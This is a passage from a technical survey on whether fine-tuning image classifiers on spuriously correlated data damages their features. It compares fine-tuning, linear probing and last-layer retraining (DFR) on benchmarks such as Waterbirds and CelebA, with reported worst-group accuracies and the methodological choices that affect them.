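The middle term is the linear probe's head loss. Fine-tuning can therefore improve the features and still lower worst-group accuracy, if the fine-tuned model's head loss exceeds the probe's by more than the gain from better features.

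### The numbers for Waterbirds and CelebA

Kirichenko and colleagues report three of the four numbers for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with standard deviations over repeated runs:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Fine-tuned model as trained | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 46.9 ± 2.8 |
| (3) Fine-tuned features, new head | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 |
| (4) Pretrained features, new head | 88.7 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 2.6 |
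| Loss due to the head, (3) − (1) | 18.0 | 41.4 |
| Net change in the features, (3) − (4) | +4.2 | +15.2 |

On both datasets, the head accounts for a large loss in worst-group accuracy. The features improved during fine-tuning on biased data, so neither result shows net damage to them.

The table lacks number 2, so a practitioner without balanced data can't use it to choose between fine-tuning and probing. It does show that fine-tuning is better only if the biased head lowers the probe's worst-group accuracy by more than 13.8 points on Waterbirds (88.7 − 74.9) and 26.2 points on CelebA.

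Kirichenko and colleagues also trained the same network from random weights. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9% as trained and 53.9% with a new head, 39.0 points below the pretrained and fine-tuned network with a new head. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, too few to learn to recognise birds from scratch. On CelebA, which has over 160,000, the network trained from random weights reached 85.0% with a new head, only 3.3 points below the pretrained and fine-tuned one and 11.9 points above a new head on the untouched ImageNet features. Those features evidently encode hair colour rather poorly, at least for a linear head, so fine-tuning on CelebA had less to damage and more to add. Damage to existing features is therefore better studied on tasks where a new head on the untouched features already has high worst-group accuracy.

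### A net gain can hide a loss

The difference (3) − (4) measures only the net of what fine-tuning added and removed. Suppose a head on the pretrained features classifies 88 of 100 minority pictures correctly, and a head on the fine-tuned features classifies 92 correctly. Fine-tuning may have corrected ten errors and introduced six new ones.

To test for this, one joins the two feature vectors end to end and refits a head on the result. For a ResNet-50 the joined vector has 4,096 numbers instead of 2,048. If this head gets 96 pictures right, the pretrained features have added 4 points to what the fine-tuned ones could do alone, which is an estimate of the hidden loss. The fine-tuned features have added 8 points to the pretrained ones. With $J$ for the joined accuracy,

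$$A_3 - A_4 = (J - A_4) - (J - A_3),$$

or 4 = 8 − 4 in the example.

The general form of this test comes from research on language models. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) consider a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. Such cases are rare, so a probe on this representation would score lower than a probe on a baseline of plain word embeddings, even though the representation contains information the embeddings lack. Instead of comparing these two scores, they train one probe on the baseline concatenated with the representation and another on the baseline concatenated with zeros, then subtract the second score from the first. The same method can test for damage from fine-tuning, with the fine-tuned features as the baseline and the pretrained features as the representation.

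Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to the layers of two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, and measured in bits how much a linear probe reduces uncertainty about the label. With simple subtraction, ELMo's second contextual layer held 0.04 bits less about coarse parts of speech than its first (0.16 against 0.20). With conditioning on the input layer, the gap was 0.02 bits (0.20 against 0.22). About half of the apparent loss between layers was information the input layer already had. Conditioning made little difference for sentiment or for names of people and places.

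The most similar work in computer vision is *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* (2022), which fits linear probes to the joined features of separately trained networks. Joining the features helped only slightly on the original distribution and much more when the task or distribution changed. Neither work joins the features of a single network from before and after fine-tuning on spuriously correlated data, and no other published work appears to do so.

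The vision result is also a reason for caution, because nobody designed those networks to differ. Two noisy versions of the same feature can average out to a better one, so a gain from joining networks does not prove that fine-tuning destroyed anything. A reasonable control is to join two networks fine-tuned with different random seeds. Joining a fine-tuned network with the pretrained features would be evidence of a loss only if it produced a larger gain than this control.

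The opposite error is also possible. A head with 4,096 inputs, trained on a few hundred examples, can overfit and score below the head trained on the fine-tuned features alone, even though its inputs include those features. Padding with zeros does not control for this, because a head cannot overfit to zeros. Padding with the pretrained features of a different, randomly chosen image would be a stricter control.

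### What a linear head can and cannot show

A refitted head measures what a linear classifier can read from the features, which the deployed model may not use. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) gives an example with small language models that had learned to write short stories, some with a twist. Fine-tuning raised the loss on stories with a twist, so judged by its behaviour, the model had lost the capability. Yet a probe on its activations could still detect a twist almost as well as before. Number 1 is therefore the relevant figure for the deployed classifier, even if number 3 is high.

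Number 3 may also be high for reasons that have little to do with fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on their own versions of Dominoes, with a digit (0 or 1) in the top half of the image as the spurious feature and something harder in the bottom half as the core feature. They trained a network from random weights on the top digits alone, then fitted a new head to classify the bottom half. It reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on coats and dresses, and 61.4% on cars and trucks. So a linear head can still read the core feature from a network that was never trained to learn it, if the feature is easy enough. With a pretrained network, number 4 is the control for this, and number 3 is hard to interpret without it.

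Low scores are also ambiguous. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) points out that the feature may survive in a non-linear form. It may also survive in an earlier layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They fitted the new head to selected features from all layers and got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. So if (3) is below (4), the core feature may still exist somewhere in the fine-tuned network, though a head on the last layer can no longer use it.

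### Choices that move the result

The details of how a head is refit can change the result by more than the effect under study. Kirichenko and colleagues refit on about 500 balanced Waterbirds images, using 2,048 features. Because there are more features than images, many different heads fit the data perfectly, and the penalty on the weights determines which one is chosen. They use an L1 penalty, which sets the weights of many features to exactly zero. Without it, number 3 falls from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Omitting the penalty only for the fine-tuned features would turn the Waterbirds gain of 4.2 points into a loss of 1.0.

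Papers also retrain the head in different ways. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) uses stochastic gradient descent with no explicit penalty, while others use an L2 penalty, which shrinks all weights without setting any to zero. Subtracting one paper's number 4 from another's number 3 is therefore risky. Even within one study, the best penalty strength may differ between the two sets of features, so a fair comparison tunes it separately for each set by the same rule.

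Several other choices matter:

- **The balanced set.** Its size depends on the rarest group. In one recent Waterbirds validation split that group has 13 images, so a balanced subset has only 52. The gap between (3) and (4) then partly reflects how easily a head can learn from so few examples.
- **The number of refits.** On CelebA, a single head fitted to one random balanced subset reached about 85%, while the average of three heads reached 88.6%.
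- **Reused training data.** When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the head on a balanced part of the training set, number 3 fell to 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. The fine-tuned extractor has already seen those images, and its features for them differ from its features for new ones. The pretrained extractor has not seen them, so reusing the data puts only the fine-tuned features at a disadvantage.
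- **The settings of the fine-tuning run.** Over eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation on Waterbirds, number 1 ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% and number 3 from 88.0% to 93.1%. Measured against the fixed 88.7% for the pretrained features, the net change runs from −0.7 to +4.4 points.

The lowest values in that range come from a run that differs from the standard one only in having ten times the weight decay. Its head loss is 63.9 points. Most of the eight results have no error bars, so −0.7 is weak evidence of damage, but it does show that the +4.2 is specific to one training recipe. On CelebA the gain is more consistent, between 12.5 and 15.2 points across four settings.

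Feature scaling has an even larger effect when the head learns from biased data. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, compare raw features, standardized features (each with a mean of zero and a variance of one) and whitened features, which are also uncorrelated with one another. The reason for the effect lies in the L2 penalty. In whitened coordinates, the ordinary penalty on raw features becomes

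$$\tau \sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, $v_j$ the weight on direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ the variance of the raw features in that direction. As in the earlier regression example, the penalty falls hardest on directions with little variance, which favours the background if it varies more strongly than the bird. Whitening makes all directions equally expensive.

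In their Waterbirds experiment, which used a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and a head fitted to the biased training data, whitening the features without using group labels raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over raw features and by 23.6 points over standardized ones. This complicates reading (3) − (1) as the accuracy lost because the head learned from biased data, since a better-conditioned fit to the same data can recover part of that loss. One can check whether the fitting recipe explains part of the gap by refitting the head on the biased data with exactly the recipe used for (3). Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference to it on CelebA or MultiNLI.

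All of this also applies to number 2, because a linear probe is a head fitted to biased data. Number 2 also depends on when training stops. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) notes that stochastic gradient descent with early stopping can find linear models with better worst-group accuracy. For (1) − (2) to reflect what a practitioner without group labels would get, neither model can be tuned with those labels, so the stopping time can't be chosen by worst-group accuracy.

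### Noise in the seeds and in the test set

For CelebA, number 4 has a standard deviation of 2.6 points even though every run uses the same pretrained extractor, so the variation must come from fitting the head, most likely from the random choice of balanced subsets. Holstege and colleagues reduce such noise by comparing methods within each seed and averaging the differences, over ten seeds for the ResNet-50. The same approach works for (3) − (4) if both heads use the same balanced subsets.

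The test set also adds noise. With 600 test images in the worst group, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 1.2 points, and with 180 images it is 2.2 points. Pairing the two models' results image by image helps here too. If only the first model is right on $b$ of the $n$ images and only the second is right on $c$, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. For $n = 600$, $b = 40$ and $c = 15$, the difference is 4.2 points with a standard error of 1.2, whereas treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 1.7.

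Taking the minimum over groups also biases the estimate of worst-group accuracy downward, though this is a smaller problem. If four groups have the same true accuracy and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the lowest estimate will on average be about 1 point too low. The bias is larger for refitted models than for the original one, because the original model's worst group lies far below the rest.

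Reporting all four numbers for every group is safer. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) shows why with a dataset of skin lesions, where the spurious feature is a patch in the picture. Refitting the head raised accuracy on the worst group, malignant lesions without a patch, from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell so much that overall accuracy declined slightly.

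### Complementary checks

Removing the spurious part of the picture tests the model with its original head. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on four versions of Waterbirds and tested each network on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey:

| Training pictures | Worst group, ordinary pictures (%) | Worst group, grey background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
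| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even a network that never saw a bird on the wrong background during training classifies birds on a grey background almost as well as one trained on grey backgrounds. In these experiments, the network's output for a whole picture is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. Removing the background therefore leaves mostly the bird's contribution, which favors the correct class even when the background would have outweighed it.

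However, a blank area is not necessarily neutral. In Dominoes, a network may treat an empty top half as a 1, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0. Swapping backgrounds avoids this problem. On nine broad ImageNet classes, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced each picture's background in seven ways. The prediction stayed the same as for the original picture 87.5% of the time with a head fitted to ordinary pictures and 92.4% of the time with a DFR head.

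Izmailov and colleagues also test how well the representation encodes the spurious feature, by fitting a second head on balanced data to predict the background or the person's gender instead of the label. This test also needs a pretrained baseline, because *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* finds spurious features in pretrained representations without any fine-tuning. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict from the representation during fine-tuning for many models, while on Waterbirds the background showed no consistent trend. A predictable background does no harm if the head ignores it, so this test is better evidence of what a biased head could exploit than of damage to the core feature.

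*Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?* (2024) fits a linear classifier to the frozen pretrained features. It then breaks down the outputs of this classifier and the fine-tuned model into interactions, which are joint effects of several parts of the input. It counts interactions present in both models as preserved knowledge and those present only in the fine-tuned model as new.

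The distance between a picture's features before and after fine-tuning is the easiest measure to compute, since it needs no labels, but it can be badly misleading. In the earlier example with one feature, the run that lost the core feature has the smaller average distance. That run ended with $-s$, which moved majority pictures by 2 and minority pictures not at all, while the run that ended with $-c$ kept the core feature but moved every picture by 2. A similarity measure that ignores rotations and uniform scaling would at least treat $-c$ as unchanged.

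## What the measurements show on standard benchmarks

Izmailov and colleagues made the widest set of before-and-after measurements. They fine-tuned 78 image models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on satellite images and 40 on chest X-rays. They also fitted DFR heads to the features each model had before fine-tuning, which gives the net change in each model's features.

The satellite images come from FMOW, a dataset for classifying 62 types of building and land use. Its groups are regions of the world, regardless of label. Africa and Oceania each supply about 2% of the training images. The training images date from before 2016, while the validation and test images date from 2016 and 2017. A head refitted on validation data therefore also adapts to newer images. This inflates the apparent head loss on FMOW, but it doesn't affect the comparison of features before and after fine-tuning, because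 both sets of features get a refitted head.

On the X-rays, the task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious feature is the chest drain used to treat it. The dataset has no healthy patients with a drain, so one of the four usual groups is missing. Izmailov and colleagues therefore fitted the new head to all the validation data without balancing it. They scored the head by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, and took the lower of the values for patients with and without a drain.

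### Little change on Waterbirds, gains elsewhere

On Waterbirds, fine-tuning improved DFR accuracy little or not at all for most models. The accuracy of ConvNext Large, a convolutional network, rose from 94.0% to 94.3%. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species, so its features already distinguished most of the birds.

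The usual ResNet-50 gained more, rising 4.7 points from 88.2% to 92.9%. But Izmailov and colleagues also report an average of 91.1% over three runs of the same kind of model, which would make the gain 2.9 points. On the other three datasets, DFR accuracy rose for every model they tested.

They conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of how well a method learns features, since a network can get excellent results there without any training of its extractor on the task. For someone looking for damage, though, this is an advantage. An extractor that starts at 94% has a lot to lose and almost nothing to gain, and the ConvNext Large lost nothing on balance. (As before, a net change near zero could still hide a loss and a gain of similar size.)

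The choice of pretrained network mattered more than the fine-tuning. A ConvNext Large with an extra round of training on ordinary ImageNet before any training on Waterbirds reached 97.2%, 2.9 points above the one without it. On CelebA, training only a new head on a pretrained ConvNext XLarge gave 88.3%, the same as Kirichenko and colleagues got with a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CelebA. The best fine-tuned model on CelebA reached 92.2%.

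Average accuracy on the training distribution was a good guide to the quality of the features, rising roughly in line with DFR accuracy on every dataset except the X-rays. Worst-group accuracy with the original head was a poorer guide. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest worst-group accuracy, 51%, but its average accuracy of 95.5% was below the 96.2% of a ConvNext XLarge. A practitioner who ranks models by worst-group accuracy with the original head may therefore discard the one with the best features.

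### Group DRO mostly changes the head

Because group DRO trains on the loss of the worst group, one might expect it to produce better features than ERM. Izmailov and colleagues checked this by refitting the head after both kinds of training, with a ResNet-50 in each case:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ERM | ERM, new head | Group DRO | Group DRO, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
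| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| FMOW | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO led ERM by 21.8 points with the models' original heads, but ERM was slightly ahead when both had new heads. On CelebA, new heads reduced the gap from 46.6 points to 1.7. The best group DRO models hardly improved with a new head, except on FMOW, where the newer validation images probably explain the gain. So group DRO had already found nearly the best head for its features, and those features were about as good as the ones ERM had learned.

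*BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) ran the reverse test. It took a network trained on CelebA with group DRO, which had a worst-group accuracy of 86.3%, froze the extractor and fitted a new head to the ordinary biased data. Worst-group accuracy fell to 40.7%, close to the 40.0% that the same procedure gave with an ERM extractor. Group DRO's extractor therefore offered almost no protection against a biased head, which fits the view that the network's robustness came from its original head.

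Features can offer some protection if they are trained to do so. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the average features of men and women together within each hair colour. With this penalty and group DRO, a fresh biased head reached 64.1%. A separate probe for gender dropped from 92.5% to 72.2%, so the features still contained much of the information about gender. The penalty requires a gender label for every training image, and results on other tasks were mixed.

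### Training without any counterexamples

The training data for all the Waterbirds models above included a few birds on the wrong background. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network without any such examples, and in their grey-background test it did almost as well as one trained only on grey backgrounds. The results were similar when they trained networks to classify the background instead of the bird.

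A harder test used ResNet-20, a small network, trained from random weights on Dominoes. The digit in the top half agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, worst-group accuracy was zero because the network relied only on the top digit. A new head could still separate 7s from 9s or coats from dresses, but it did poorly at separating cars from trucks. At 95% and 99%, a new head did nearly as well on all three tasks as a network trained on images without the spurious digit.

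The core feature was thus hard to recover only when the correlation was perfect and the core feature was much more complicated than the spurious one. These networks were not pretrained, however, so the results show whether a biased dataset stops a network from learning a feature, but not whether it makes a network forget one it has already learned.

### Frozen features can match group DRO

The strongest evidence for freezing the extractor comes from Mehta, Albiero and colleagues' *You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations* (2022). They froze a range of pretrained networks and trained only a linear head on the biased Waterbirds training set, without balancing the groups. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

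Their best probe reached 90.1%, slightly above the 89.2% they quote for group DRO on a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50. The extractor was ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer pretrained on SWAG, a huge collection of images labelled by their hashtags, and then trained further on ImageNet. Most of their other probes did far worse:

| Pretraining data | Type of network | Number of networks | Worst-group accuracy of the probe (%) |
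|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet | 5 | 61.2 to 69.7 |
| ImageNet | RegNetY (convolutional) | 7 | 62.2 to 67.5 |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 4 | 57.8 to 66.7 |
| SWAG | RegNetY | 3 | 80.8 to 84.4 |
| SWAG | Vision transformer | 3 | 74.9 to 82.1 |
| SWAG, then ImageNet | RegNetY | 3 | 83.1 to 87.4 |
| SWAG, then ImageNet | Vision transformer | 3 | 77.8 to 90.1 |

Probes on networks pretrained only on ImageNet all scored below 70%. Larger networks did not fix this, and a ResNet-152 scored 67.1%, less than a ResNet-50. Scores rose a great deal with more pretraining data and with the second round of training on ImageNet, which added 8 points for ViT-H-14.

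Mehta and colleagues also credit the transformer architecture, but their results give mixed support for this. With SWAG alone, the largest RegNetY scored 84.4% and ViT-H-14 scored 82.1%. Izmailov and colleagues saw no clear difference between convolutional networks and transformers. Their ConvNext Large reached 88.9% worst-group accuracy after full fine-tuning, before any refitting, compared with the 89.3% that other researchers had reported for a vision transformer.

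Mehta and colleagues compared a probe on a very large network, ViT-H-14, with full fine-tuning of a much smaller one. They did not fine-tune ViT-H-14 on Waterbirds, so its 90.1% does not show that freezing beats fine-tuning. ConvNext Large's 88.9% suggests that a strong pretrained network can do well whether it is frozen or fine-tuned.

### A probe and full fine-tuning on the same network

With a ResNet-50, Mehta and colleagues' probe scored 69.7%, and they quote 72.6% from earlier work for full fine-tuning with ERM. Full fine-tuning scored 74.9% for Kirichenko and colleagues and 68.9% for Izmailov and colleagues. Fine-tuning was therefore between 0.8 points worse and 5.2 points better than the probe, depending on the source.

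The probe's score also fills the gap in the four-way comparison of the previous section, though only roughly, since the numbers come from different studies:

| ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy (%) | Biased head | Head refitted on balanced data | Loss due to the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features | 69.7 | 88.2 to 88.7 | about 19 |
| Fine-tuned features | 68.9 to 74.9 | 91.1 to 92.9 | 18 to 22 |

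A biased head lowers the score in both rows by about 20 points. Full fine-tuning improved the features by less than 5 points. But whitening had a 13.5-point effect, so the recipe for fitting a biased head could change the first column by more than the difference between its rows.

Mehta and colleagues also list overall accuracies of 85.1% for the probe and 97.3% for the fine-tuned network, but the two figures are probably not comparable. Waterbirds on land make up 642 of the 5,794 test images. The fine-tuned network gets 72.6% of these right and misses about 176, so its accuracy over all test images cannot be above 97.0%, even if it makes no other mistake. The 97.3% must therefore be the usual average weighted by each group's share of the training set, while the 85.1% is apparently a plain average over the test images.

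LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, also trained both the last layer alone and the whole network, for ResNets of several sizes. Giving the two classes equal weight improved larger networks' results on Waterbirds under both methods. On CelebA, class balancing raised worst-group accuracy overall but did not increase the benefit of using a larger network. They used the SGD optimiser for the last layer and AdamW for full fine-tuning, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the feature extractor's weights.

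Comparisons of this kind are hard to find for current backbones such as DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels. *$A^2$* (2026) uses DFR on frozen DINOv2 features as a baseline on Waterbirds, Spawrious and MetaShift, without fine-tuning on the biased data first. That is reasonable for comparing balanced refitting with a way of cropping images, but it doesn't show how fine-tuning would affect DINOv2's features.

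### Why a probe on good features can still be biased

A head trained on a frozen extractor can rely on the water in the background even when the extractor contains an excellent bird detector. Holstege and colleagues show how this happens with artificial data. Each of their 1,000 training examples has one core feature, one spurious feature and many coordinates that contain only noise. The spurious feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and is five times as large as the core feature.

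A logistic regression on these data relied heavily on the spurious feature and used the noise coordinates to memorise the examples that this feature got wrong. Memorising became easier with more noise coordinates. The core feature was available, but using it to fit the training set required a large weight. The model could fit the same data with smaller weights overall by relying on the large spurious feature and memorising the exceptions.

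After whitening, the classifier was almost perfectly accurate on the worst group as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than examples. For larger numbers of noise coordinates, the theorem gives limiting weights, in this example, of about 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the spurious one, once both are on the same scale.

A probe on Waterbirds could similarly memorise the minority images, because a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and the training set has only 240 of these images. However, Holstege and colleagues measured the benefit of whitening on fine-tuned features, so the benefit might be larger or smaller for features that haven't been fine-tuned.

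Full fine-tuning does not necessarily remove a bias that a classifier would have had without it. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) detects spurious correlations directly from a classifier's weights by comparing the weights with the embeddings of words unrelated to any class. The correlations it finds persist in fully fine-tuned models and carry over to other backbones, where they reduce accuracy on the tested ImageNet classes by up to 95%.

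### Settings that change the outcome

Studies disagree partly because they differ in the details of full fine-tuning, most of which affect the head much more than the features.

Izmailov and colleagues also varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. On CelebA, the model trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy, about 5 points below the best setting, but it was the best model after they refitted the head. Using no weight decay was also competitive on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Some weight decay seemed to improve the features only on FMOW.

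For ERM, DFR accuracy was close to its final level within 5 epochs (passes through the training data) on every dataset. Further training generally did not reduce it, even where worst-group accuracy with the original head got worse. If fine-tuning steadily eroded the core feature, DFR accuracy should have declined as training continued. This comparison could have missed a loss within the first 5 epochs.

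Methods that balance the data show a much larger effect of training time. In these CelebA results from Izmailov and colleagues, early stopping picks the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data:

| CelebA, worst-group accuracy (%) | Early stopping, original head | Early stopping, new head | Full training, original head | Full training, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes sampled equally | 76.8 | 89.6 | 46.1 | 88.3 |
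| Groups sampled equally | 83.7 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 85.4 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 91.1 | 66.3 | 90.4 |

With equal sampling of classes, long training lowered accuracy by 30.7 points, but by only 1.3 points after refitting the head, so nearly all of the drop came from the head. With equal sampling of groups, 4.4 points of the drop remained after refitting. That is larger than the variation between the three runs (standard deviations of 0.3 and 1.5 points), so long training may have damaged the features in this case. But this result is the most extreme of several comparisons, which makes it less convincing than it would be alone. On Waterbirds, the DFR accuracy of group DRO also declined somewhat with long training.

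**Class balancing.** LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting. CelebA has 5.7 times as many pictures of other hair colours as of blond hair, so sampling the classes equally means showing each blond picture 5.7 times as often as each non-blond one. The network sees the 1,387 pictures of blond men so often that it memorises them. Giving blond pictures a larger weight in the loss caused the same collapse.

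The alternative is to discard pictures from the larger class. This works well on CelebA because it raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9% without repeating any of them. With a ConvNeXt-V2 Base, it gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, the best result of the methods LaBonte and colleagues tried. On Waterbirds it makes results worse, because cutting the larger class, landbirds, to the size of the other leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

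LaBonte and colleagues got their best result on Waterbirds, 81.1%, by removing only enough landbirds to leave two for every waterbird, then sampling the classes equally. They could choose this ratio without group labels because the ratio with the highest worst-class accuracy also had the highest worst-group accuracy.

**Model size.** They also fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 networks of six sizes. With suitable class balancing, larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, greater size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy. These scores come from the original heads, so the gains could reflect better features, better use of them, or both.

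Data augmentation can make the learned features themselves worse. MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, lowered DFR accuracy on FMOW from 42% to 30%, though it helped on Waterbirds and CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending makes detailed satellite images too hard to learn from. Erasing random rectangles from images hurt performance on Waterbirds, perhaps because a rectangle is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background.

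LaBonte and colleagues found another difference between groups that remains after class balancing. They measured how widely each group's features in a fine-tuned network spread along their main direction of variation (the largest eigenvalue of the group's covariance matrix). Within the same class, the minority group was almost always more spread out than the majority group. The class with the greatest imbalance usually also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups.

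They call this spectral imbalance and suggest it contributes to the gap. It could equally be a by-product, since a network that has learned little about waterbirds on land may scatter their features more widely. Estimates of a group's largest eigenvalue also tend to be too high when the group has as few as 56 images. The measurements come from fine-tuned networks, so attributing the imbalance to fine-tuning would require the same measurements of the pretrained features.

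### Why the distortion results look worse

Across the ten distribution shifts that Kumar and colleagues tested, full fine-tuning scored an average of 7 points lower than probing. But on the benchmarks here, it rarely seems to harm the core features. The two sets of results differ in at least three ways.

The first difference is the kind of shift. Kumar and colleagues tested on drawings, other continents or new subtypes of animal, much of which the training data did not cover. A Waterbirds test picture combines a familiar kind of bird with a familiar kind of background, and the training set includes 240 examples of even the unusual combinations. The theory of feature distortion predicts the most harm where training leaves some directions untouched, so Waterbirds should be a mild case. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the unusual combinations from the training set, worst-group accuracy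 fell from 73.8% to 38.4%. But a head that puts more weight on the background would produce the same fall, and the network's 94% accuracy on grey backgrounds favours that explanation.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on pretraining. ImageNet contains nothing much like a satellite image or a chest X-ray, so networks have to learn new features for FMOW and the X-rays, and the gains there are unsurprising. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning did better than probing when they started from a weaker pretrained model. Weak pretraining cannot explain the Waterbirds result for ConvNext Large, however. Its pretrained features were excellent, so according to the theory fine-tuning should have done harm, but its DFR accuracy did not fall.

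The remaining difference, and perhaps the most important, is the head. Kumar and colleagues kept the fine-tuned head, while DFR replaces it. This can matter a lot even for a very good network. The ConvNext Large with the extra ImageNet training scored 88.9% before refitting and 97.2% after. Someone who saw only the first number might well conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the features.

A model with distorted features can still get a good DFR score, since a new head can often make up for the distortion. The benchmark results are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning usually leaves the core feature readable, but little evidence of how well the original head will perform on inputs unlike the training data. Measuring how much of the 7-point gap is due to the head would require refitting the heads of those models on labelled examples from the new distributions and comparing them with heads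 fitted to the pretrained features in the same way.

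## Retraining only the last layer

If most of the error on minority groups comes from the head, one can replace it with a new head fit to data without the shortcut. The previous sections used deep feature reweighting (DFR) to measure features, but Kirichenko and colleagues proposed it as a way to repair models intended for use.

### The procedure

1. Fine-tune the pretrained network on the biased training set with ERM, without weighting groups or classes.
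2. Run the held-out examples through the extractor and store their features.
3. Build a balanced subset by keeping every example of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each other group.
4. Standardize the features to a mean of zero and a variance of one, using statistics from the data that will train the new head.
5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
6. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the ten sets of weights.

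With two classes labelled $y_i = \pm 1$ and standardized features $z_i$, the fit minimises

$$\lVert v\rVert_1 + C\sum_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(v^{\top}z_i+b)}\big),$$

where $v$ holds the weights of the head, $b$ is a constant and $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. A smaller $C$ means a heavier penalty and more weights at exactly zero. $C$ is the only hyperparameter, and Kirichenko and colleagues try seven values from 0.01 to 1. They fit heads on one half of the validation set, pick the $C$ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on the whole set.

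Each balanced subset leaves out most of the data. The CelebA validation set has 19,867 images but only 182 blond men, so a subset contains 4 × 182 = 728 images, less than 4% of the total. Drawing more subsets uses more of the discarded images, although the same 182 blond men appear every time. Averaging the linear heads trained on these subsets adds no computation at test time, because the average is also a single linear head.

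It would seem less wasteful to keep all the images and show the rare ones more often. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this with a sampler that first picks a group at random and then an example from it:

| Data for the new head | How the groups are balanced | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Rare examples repeated | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| Training set | Equal subsets (DFR) | 90.2 | 80.7 |
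| Held-out set | Rare examples repeated | 89.2 | 67.7 |
| Held-out set | Equal subsets (DFR) | 92.9 | 88.3 |

Heads trained on equal subsets did better than heads trained with repeated examples in every case. The gap on held-out Waterbirds images is small because the standard validation set has each type of bird evenly split between land and water backgrounds. The heads with repeated examples were also trained differently, with ten epochs of stochastic gradient descent, so the method of balancing may not explain the whole difference.

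In theory, repeating minority examples should help little. If a linear head can classify all its training examples correctly, unpenalised gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. Although removing majority examples can change this boundary, repeating minority examples can't, because the boundary depends only on which examples are in the set.

### Why held-out data works better

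Refitting the last layer on held-out data beats refitting it on the training set by 2.7 points on Waterbirds and 7.6 on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch described earlier between the features the extractor produces for images it was trained on and those it produces for new images.

The amount of data could also matter. A balanced subset of the Waterbirds training set has only 4 × 56 = 224 images, compared with about 500 from the validation set. On CelebA the training subset is larger, with 5,548 images compared with 728 held-out ones, but it still gave the worse head, so the mismatch must be the main problem there.

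Another experiment supports this for CelebA but not for Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the data before they trained the extractor, then used those same images to fit the head:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor trained without minority groups, original head | 31.9 | 21.7 | 66.0 | 8.4 |
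| The same extractor, new head on a balanced part of the training set | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
| Extractor trained on all groups, new head on a balanced part of the training set | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |

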